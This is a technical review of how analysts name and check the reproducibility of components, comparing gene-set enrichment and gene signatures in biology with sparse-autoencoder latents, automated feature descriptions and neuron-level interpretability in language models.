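An algorithm returns a component as an unnamed set of weights on genes or direction in a network's activations. To name it, biologists usually compare its top genes with gene sets of known function, while interpretability researchers read the texts that most activate an SAE latent and look for what they have in common. Both methods can give convincing names to components chosen at random, so researchers need to test the name separately.

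### Enrichment tests

Databases such as Gene Ontology group genes into thousands of overlapping sets, such as "muscle contraction" or "T cell activation". An over-representation test compares a list of genes with one of these sets. Suppose that $N$ genes could have ended up on the list, that $K$ of them belong to the set, and that the list has $n$ genes. The probability that a random list would share at least $x$ genes with the set is

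$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{\min(K,n)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric test, and the $N$ genes are its background. For example, an experiment detects 20 genes, five of which belong to the set "muscle contraction". Four genes differ between patients and controls, and three of them are in the set. There are 4,845 ways to choose four genes from 20, and 155 of them include at least three from the set, so the p-value is 155/4,845, or 0.032.

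Gene set enrichment analysis, or GSEA, ranks all detected genes from the most increased to the most decreased, so it doesn't need a cutoff for which genes go on the list. In the simplest version, the software goes down the ranking with a running total, adding $1/K$ for each of the $K$ genes in the set and subtracting $1/(N-K)$ for each of the other $N-K$ genes. The enrichment score is the value of the total where it is furthest from zero. If three of ten genes belong to the set and they rank first, second and fourth, the score is $1 - 1/7$, or 0.86. To calculate a p-value, the software shuffles either the sample labels or the genes many times and recalculates the score each time.

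### Labels that come from the background

The background should contain only genes that could have made the list. If the researcher in the example adds 20 genes that aren't in the set and that the tissue doesn't express, the p-value drops from 0.032 to 0.004 even though the data haven't changed.

*Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) describes three sources of bias in enrichment analysis. Each measuring technology covers some kinds of gene better than others, some genes never give a usable signal, and each tissue expresses its own selection of genes. In one of the paper's examples, a study of human muscle before and after bed rest ran about 40,000 t-tests without correcting for the number of tests. The enrichment analysis identified metabolism and protein pathways, and the researchers took this as evidence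 that their gene list was accurate. But these pathways are prominent in muscle anyway, so a poor list of muscle genes could have produced the same labels.

The choice of background can have a large effect. In one experiment on liver cells, RNA-seq detected 15,635 of 39,297 annotated genes. If all 200 genes in a set were detected, a random list of 1,000 detected genes will typically contain about 13 of them. With all 39,297 genes as the background, only five would be expected by chance, so the random list appears enriched for the set, with a p-value of about 0.002.

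That experiment comes from *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022), which also audited 186 articles from 2019. Only eight of the 197 over-representation analyses described an appropriate background, and only 119 of the 221 analyses with a statistical test described a correction for multiple testing. Some researchers may have done the analysis properly without reporting these details. In a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, quality had almost no relation to the journal's rank or the article's citations.

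In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) found 207 significant pathways in an experiment on leukaemia cells when they used the detected genes as the background, and another 601 when they used all annotated genes. In simulations with the wrong background, some false pathways were significant every time, including ones related to cancer. A researcher studying leukaemia would probably find a cancer-related label convincing.

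Correlation between genes causes more false labels, because the hypergeometric test treats genes as independent, as does the comparison of signatures with random gene sets. Shuffling sample labels in GSEA preserves the correlations, but it requires enough samples. With three samples per group, as in all seven experiments that Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.05. Researchers with so few samples often shuffle genes instead, which ignores the correlations.

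The databases are also uneven, because biologists have studied some genes far more than others. *FunSet*, a paper on an enrichment tool, tested one list of predicted cancer genes against the 2013 and 2018 versions of Gene Ontology. The newer version gave 630 significant terms, 364 of them new, and 64 of the old terms were no longer significant.

With hundreds of significant terms, researchers can choose the ones that fit their story. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* identified 40 studies that had used a biased enrichment method to analyze microRNAs, short RNA molecules that reduce the activity of other genes. Several of these studies reported a few appealing terms, although hundreds of others were equally enriched.

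### Labels for eigengenes 1 to 200

Daigle, Deng and colleagues (2010), in *Using Pre-existing Microarray Datasets to Increase Experimental Power*, applied SVD to 4,440 public microarrays covering 9,105 genes. To label eigengenes 1 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 200, they ranked the genes by the size of their weights and ran a test much like the simple version of GSEA. All nine received labels. The first was associated with translation (the building of proteins), the fourth with T cell activation, the tenth with muscle contraction and the 200th with blood coagulation, among other terms. Daigle and colleagues concluded that each eigengene describes a relatively distinct biological process.

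The labels are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The table lists the three most significant terms for each eigengene, with a cutoff of 0.05 and no stated correction for the number of terms tested, so some terms would pass by chance. The terms that passed by chance would often still look coherent, because many gene sets overlap. For eigengene 50, the table lists "regulation of phagocytosis" and "positive regulation of phagocytosis", each with six genes. The second set is part of the first, so these must be the same six genes. Labels also don't identify a component uniquely, since eigengenes 2 and 5 are at right angles but both labelled as cell division.

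The lower-ranked eigengenes do contain real information. When Daigle and colleagues used the compendium to help find genes whose expression differs between cancerous and healthy prostate tissue, they got the best results with 2,220 eigengenes, about half of the total. A randomised compendium never improved on the ordinary method. But this result depends on the eigengenes' combined contribution and doesn't test any individual label.

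Random mixtures of the eigengenes preserve the correlations between genes, so labeling them would be a good test. If the mixtures got equally coherent labels, the label of eigengene 200 would reflect only the tendency of related genes to vary together.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, they took the ten sentences from one collection with the highest activation. Two people then looked for a shared pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen.

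Both people found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of the random sets of sentences. The top sentences did have something in common, but this was no more likely for a neuron than for a random direction.

The patterns also changed from one collection to another. Neuron 221's top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, its top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and its top sentences from the novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

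Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to one another and share a topic. The activations from each collection occupy a different region, so a different group of sentences is furthest along the same direction in each collection.

Some neurons were consistently associated with particular words. For 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in all four collections. By chance, this would happen in fewer than one in ten million pairs. But within a single collection, 23–30% of pairs showed such a trend, so most of the trends found in one collection didn't appear in all four.

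### Automated descriptions of latents

SAEs have far too many latents for people to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used procedure for labeling them automatically, following earlier work in which GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record when each latent is active. They then show another language model 40 passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a short description.

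A scoring model receives the description and new passages. In the older method, simulation scoring, the model predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In detection, the model predicts whether each passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used, it labels whether marked tokens fit the description. A score of 0.5 is chance for both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores matched human ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

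### What a high score can hide

Heap and colleagues found that even latents from random networks can score well. A poor description can score well if it is both written and tested using only the strongest activations. When Paulo and colleagues generated descriptions from the top examples alone, the descriptions were specific but missed many weaker activations. They could detect this only because the test passages came from each tenth of the activation range. When they instead generated descriptions from examples across the whole range, some were too broad to be useful.

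*ScopeSAE* (2026) still scores latents from their top-activating passages alone. GPT-4o uses the same passages to describe a latent and to score it, which is a form of double dipping. The paper also checks GPT-4o's answers against those of human annotators, but agreement between them doesn't show how a latent behaves on other text.

Negative examples can also be too easy. Suppose a latent is active only in passages about insulin doses, which make up 0.01% of all text, and its label is "medical text", which fits 2%. The label fits every activating passage and only 2% of the random passages where the latent is inactive, so it scores 99% accuracy on a balanced detection test. Yet the latent is active in only one in 200 of the passages that fit the label. If the negative examples were other medical passages, accuracy would fall to 50%. *DECODE* (2026), for example, still samples its negatives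 at random.

Scores also depend on which texts the researcher uses. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored latents from two language models after changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model writing the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. Average scores were fairly stable, but on three of the four measures, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. Some dependence on the text collection is legitimate, because a latent for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia, but the rankings also changed between two general collections of web text.

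In one of the models, lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores across draws. Averaging over several draws would help. If the share for one draw is $r$, the share for an average of $k$ draws is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.18$, we would need to average 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good". For simulation scores, $r$ was about zero, so averaging a few draws would probably not be enough. The collections were small, at 320,000 tokens each, and larger ones might give steadier scores.

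### Scoring without reading the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the test passages can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE latents, stores fuzzing results for an SAE on GPT-2. The activating passages in those results are 17 tokens long and nearly always centred on the strongest activation. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

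Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software because the website doesn't store them, but a rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969 without relying on the least certain part of the reconstruction. Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle token as a clue, but only 16 passages per model could have revealed this. The scores may therefore still reflect the descriptions, although their level alone doesn't establish this. Chen also found that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software showed the model writing the description ten of the 50 passages later used to test that description.

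The remedy is to cut the passages at random positions and compare real descriptions with shuffled ones. When Chen did this for simulation scoring, the best rule based on position alone had a correlation of 0.015 with the real activations. A commercial model reached 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions were therefore informative but far from complete.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) evaluates latents without describing them. One of its methods, intruder detection, tests whether a judge can spot a passage that doesn't activate the latent among passages that do. This avoids errors in the wording of a label, but Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions might well pass this test too, since the sentences that activated them most also had something in common.

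### Testing a label

Labels are useful even when many are wrong, because they let a researcher search 100,000 latents for the few that might matter. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring that many by detection costs about $600. Bora and colleagues similarly consider enrichment analysis excellent for generating hypotheses but not for confirming them.

To confirm a label, a researcher should first test it on passages from the whole activation range and report the results for weak and strong activations separately. A label that fits only the top tenth of activations may still be useful if the researcher states that limit.

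The second test uses hard negatives, which are passages that fit the label or come close but don't activate the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. It also tests descriptions on passages from different articles than those used to write them, and has two language models test each other's descriptions. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples to supposed reasoning latents served the same purpose as hard negatives.

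The label should also hold in a second collection of text, chosen to differ from the first. Neuron 221 would have failed this test. Researchers can also generate new examples from the label, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did for image networks. One neuron had two candidate labels, based on its top images: "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Generated images of the first activated the neuron 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the second. This test checks only whether the concept activates the neuron, so researchers still need hard negatives to find out what else does.

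Tests on generated text have found similar failures in language models. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight latents that had label scores above 0.9 but never activated on new text written to activate them. The way the new passages began may explain three of these failures. The paper also found latents with low label scores that responded reliably to new text and seemed meaningful on inspection, so a low score can reflect a poor description of a good latent.

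Even an accurate description of when a latent is active may miss what it does. One latent that Paulo and colleagues found in Google's Gemma 2 had a detection score of only 0.6 because no simple description covered the texts that activated it. When they activated it themselves, the model produced words related to reputation.

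## Whether the same components come back

Naming a component is of little use if the component disappears when someone repeats the analysis. In the early 2000s, several groups published gene lists that predicted breast cancer patients' outcomes about equally well but had very few genes in common. Similarly, two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well with substantially different latents.

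### Seventy genes from 96 patients

The best-known list came from Laura van 't Veer and colleagues, who in 2002 picked the 70 genes most strongly correlated with whether a patient's cancer spread within five years. It later became a commercial test. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) describes how little such lists overlapped. Another group's list of 456 genes shared only 17 with a longer, 231-gene version of van 't Veer's list, and two with a third group's list.

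The groups had used different patients, arrays and statistical methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. Ein-Dor and colleagues removed these differences by repeatedly applying van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's own data, which covered 96 patients and 5,852 usable genes. They drew random sets of 77 patients and selected the top 70 genes from each. Any two sets had at least 58 patients in common, but their gene lists shared only 33.7 genes on average.

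To imitate separate groups of patients, the researchers then drew 77 patients with replacement, so the same patient could appear more than once. The average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists of 70 genes would share less than one on average, so the overlap was well above chance, but more than four in five genes on a typical list would be missing from another. The overlap between separate groups may be even lower, because all of these groups came from the same 96 people.

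The choice of genes made little difference to the predictions. Ein-Dor and colleagues also built predictors from the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on. Seven of these sets predicted as well as the top 70, including the set ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated this with 1,000 other divisions of the patients, more than 70% produced at least one lower-ranked set that matched the top 70. Each division left only 19 patients for testing, so sets of somewhat different quality could easily get the same score.

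### Why the ranking changes

The instability comes from having many nearly equal candidates and too few patients to rank them. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 1,234 genes were associated with the outcome. If a gene's true correlation with the outcome is $r$, its measured correlation in $n$ patients has a standard error of roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $n = 77$, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.1, which agrees with what Ein-Dor and colleagues measured. The top genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 and independent errors, the weaker gene will rank above the stronger one in about 36% of studies. With ten times as many patients, this would still happen in about 13%.

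Many of the 1,234 genes probably reflect proliferation. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that patients belong to unrecognised subgroups, each with its own important genes. A gene's correlation with the outcome would then depend on how many patients from its subgroup were in the sample.

According to *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability*, Michiels and colleagues found in 2005 that the gene lists from seven published cancer studies were highly unstable, and they recommended validating signatures by random resampling.

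Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets to get 1,372 samples and measured the overlap directly. The overlap grew steadily with sample size but was still only about 17% with 600 samples. The predictions were much more consistent, and with 300 samples, different signatures agreed on the predicted outcome up to 95% of the time.

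Published signatures agreed less well. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis* also describes a comparison of nine of them on seven breast cancer datasets. The signatures were about equally accurate overall, but fewer than half of the individual predictions agreed. Kim's signatures were all derived in the same way from the same kind of array, whereas the nine published ones differed in much more than their genes.

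### Module preservation statistics

Researchers can avoid some of this instability by keeping a module's gene list fixed and measuring how those genes behave in a second dataset, as Peter Langfelder, Steve Horvath and colleagues proposed in 2011. If they instead cluster the second dataset from scratch, a small change in the correlations may split one module into two, making it unclear whether the original module has come back.

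Their module preservation statistics measure two properties. Density is high if the genes still correlate strongly with one another. Connectivity is preserved if the genes that were most central to the module in the first dataset are also the most central in the second. The software computes each measure $T$ for the module and for many random groups of equally many genes in the new data, and converts it to

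$$Z = \frac{T_{\text{module}} - \mathrm{mean}(T_{\text{random}})}{\mathrm{sd}(T_{\text{random}})}$$

The summary score is the average of a density Z and a connectivity Z, each the median of several Z scores. By convention, a summary score below 2 means no evidence of preservation, and one above 10 means strong evidence.

For example, suppose the genes in a module have an average correlation of 0.30 in the new data, while random groups average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Z for this measure is then 12.5. The average varies less between large random groups than between small ones, so a large module can get a high score even if its correlations are fairly weak. A high score also doesn't show why the genes vary together. If both datasets contain the same mixture of tissues or the same kind of batch effect, a module that reflects this shared feature will be well preserved.

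An interpretability researcher could use the same statistics to check whether a group of SAE latents stays together in new text. Because this check would keep the SAE fixed, researchers have to train another SAE to find out whether the latents themselves come back.

### SAEs from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that set their initial weights. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose matched them between SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity between pairs is as high as possible.

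They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of a layer in GPT-2, the closest one to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But 0.7 is still a fairly loose standard, because each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

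Each additional SAE turned up fewer new latents, but still some. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Latents without a counterpart tended to have lower description scores, though some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its partner in a second SAE was only about 0.1. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

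SAEs can agree simply because they started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs made by Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

### Reappearance rates on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each individual latent comes back. They chose one of their 96 SAEs as a reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. If $\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the reference SAE and $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in SAE $k$, the estimated probability of reappearing is

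$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)},\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

The expression in braces equals 1 if SAE $k$ contains a close enough match and 0 otherwise. The average over all latents was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

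The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two groups by removing random sets of latents from the SAE's output. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44%). Even so, removing unstable latents changed the reconstruction only slightly and harmed the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones did.

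Unstable latents also tended to respond to more superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could predict whether a latent was stable from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

Measuring stability can also reveal a failure that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many could still get high description scores. But recurrence alone doesn't make a component meaningful. PCA returns the same components every time someone runs it on the same data, including waves in data that do not oscillate.

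### Why 30% and 75% are not comparable

Both figures estimate the share of one SAE's latents that reappear in another, but they come from very different measurements:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Latents per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Matching | One-to-one, same partner in both pairings | Any latent in the other SAE |
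| Share that reappears | 30% | 75% |

Both groups found almost the same matches with and without the one-to-one rule, but requiring the encoders to match as well can make a large difference. In one set of SAEs from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), about 50% of latents had a match by decoder direction, but only about 35% met Paulo and Belrose's full criterion.

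The proportion of shared latents also depends on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that it was smaller for larger SAEs trained on the same model. The difference between 30% and 75% is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 has a more definite set of features than Llama.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less well. One with 62 active latents per token explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with only 32 explained 86%.

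### More training data

An SAE can perform well long before its latents settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference. The share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose much more slowly. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

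| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token. Even with 5 million tokens, its latents were somewhat related to those in the reference. Pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, but the directions were seldom close enough to count as shared.

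These percentages measure the effect of using less data, not of changing the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. Among more than 16,000 latents, this would hardly ever happen by chance, so the SAEs apparently had the same random start. Agreement between different seeds could be lower. Training a second reference SAE on 500 million tokens with a different seed would show how much agreement is possible with that much data.

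### Pooling and weight penalties

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

Pooling requires several training runs and discards latents that only a few SAEs find, some of which may be real. The further training also moved some latents towards less reproducible directions. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions can help with reconstruction and are not merely random artefacts.

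Jedryszek and Crook tried a method that takes less compute, adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On a small Pythia model, the percentage of live latents that met the strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also shrank about 90% of the latents to nothing. At one setting, 1,699 latents were live with the penalty and 16,384 without it. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less sharply than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

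The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The success rate was 13.0% with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid description, and counting them as failures lowers it to 8%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, so a smaller SAE without the penalty might do as well, but they did not test this.

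### Pathways and subspaces

Drier and Domany recount in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same...?* that supporters of the breast cancer signatures defended them by arguing that lists with different genes still reflect the same biological processes. Some evidence supports this. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* found that van 't Veer's list and a wound-healing signature shared only two genes but were enriched for the same 142 sets of related genes.

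This is weaker support than it seems, because lists can share a pathway just by coming from the same large pool. Suppose we draw two lists of 70 genes at random from the 1,234 genes associated with survival, and 250 of those 1,234 belong to the cell cycle. The lists will share only about four genes, but each will include about 14 cell-cycle genes, so both will probably get the same label. The recurring pathway is a real property of the whole pool, not of either list in particular.

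*Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer* used a better design for finding such pathways. It derived 1,000 signatures of 100 genes each from random groups of 80 patients, then analysed the pathways in those signatures. This shows which pathways recur when only the patients change.

Gerasimov and colleagues similarly propose that many unstable SAE latents lie in a subspace that every SAE finds but each divides up differently, much as eigengenes with equal singular values can rotate within their plane. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs nearly always recovered the other 80, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs found similar planes.

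The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable latents occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Part of this gap may arise because there were five times as many stable latents, and larger sets tend to have a higher effective rank. A subspace with 60% of all dimensions would also contain, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length, so finding similar subspaces in two SAEs is not surprising in itself.

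In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder directions, then applied it to another SAE. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents it flags, was about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. Labelling every latent as unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same region in different SAEs.

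The subspace in GPT-2 is only partly comparable to a pathway. A pathway has a name and known members, which biologists established largely from other experiments. The subspace has hundreds of dimensions and no independent description, so a researcher can't tell what the model represents there just from knowing that it recurs.

### When an unstable decomposition is enough

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Many uses don't require a unique decomposition. A latent that reliably detects spam in new text is useful even if another SAE would divide the same information between two latents.

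Ein-Dor and colleagues made the same distinction for genes. A list of 70 genes can give good predictions because its errors partly average out, even if hundreds of other lists would predict equally well. But they warned that being on the list is not good evidence that a gene is important in cancer. Several genes with known roles in cancer ranked well below the top 70, so researchers looking for drug targets should consider all the genes associated with survival.

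Instability is a more serious problem for claims that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to check, for instance, that it will never lie. If a third of an SAE's latents appear in none of eight other SAEs, failing to find a latent for lying in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent lying. Claims about the number of features, or about how a concept splits into narrower ones, also depend on the particular SAE.

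### Back to individual neurons

A network's neurons need no fitting, so they are the same every time a researcher analyses the network. In this work, "neurons" are the hidden units of a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Researchers had largely turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

Nick Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one job and grew into related ones. One neuron first detected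 "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90%, since it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. It is also a judgement made after looking at the neuron, and people can find a pattern in the top examples of most random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in BERT. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that some researchers are unconvinced: Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

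*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, includes a test of how many neurons a model needs. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token in the relevant parts of each layer of a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this test to 23 models, allowing the same increase in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is easy to understand, a researcher would have far more of them to examine in a large model.

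In November 2026, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for a question about a password cracker and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John" (the password cracker is called John the Ripper). An automated description based on what activated the neuron didn't mention "John".

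This claim is narrower than saying that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Further support for neurons comes from transcoders, which are trained to imitate what an MLP does to its input, using a large dictionary of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. They trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Their counts imply the following reappearance rates:

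| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that reappeared | Other features that reappeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Only about 22,000 of the largest transcoder's features recurred, close to the number of neuron poles in the layer (20,480). Neuron features made up about half of these, compared with 78% in the smallest transcoder.

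The other features failed to recur partly because training had barely changed many of them. Their encoder directions had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting points, compared with about zero for neuron features. This may depend on how the transcoder is trained. In another type of transcoder, most of the live features moved well away from their starting points, and a substantial number recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also didn't study SAEs like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, which work on the running total between layers rather than on an MLP.

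A drawback of using neurons instead of a learned dictionary is that some narrow patterns have no neuron of their own. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single transcoder feature or neuron that best detected each one. The strongest example for the chosen feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, but the strongest example for the chosen neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret across their full range of activations.

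Neurons are also stable only as long as the network stays the same. The "John" neuron is there every time someone runs Llama 3.1 8B, but if Meta trained the model again from a different random start, the new model might not have a matching neuron. To find out whether such a neuron is typical, researchers would have to train several networks, just as they now train several SAEs.

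## Failed replications and how they were traced

Two SAEs or two groups of patients can give different components even when nobody has made a mistake. Other replications fail because the original result was wrong. Three checks help identify the cause. Researchers can rerun an analysis on the same data to look for errors in the computation. They can repeat the study on new data to see whether the result depended on the original samples. Or they can hold a prediction rule fixed, such as a gene signature or a probe, and count its errors on new cases. A result can pass one check and fail another. The breast cancer gene lists changed between sets of patients but predicted about equally well. A flawed analysis gives the same flawed answer every time someone reruns it.

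### Rerunning and repeating published analyses

In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues tried to rerun analyses from 18 articles that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts worked independently on one table or figure from each article. They reproduced two in principle and six partially or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce the other ten. The main obstacle was missing data, although the Nature journals had required authors to deposit microarray data publicly since 2002, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* Most discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or the processing. The ten results may still be correct, but the analysts could not check them.

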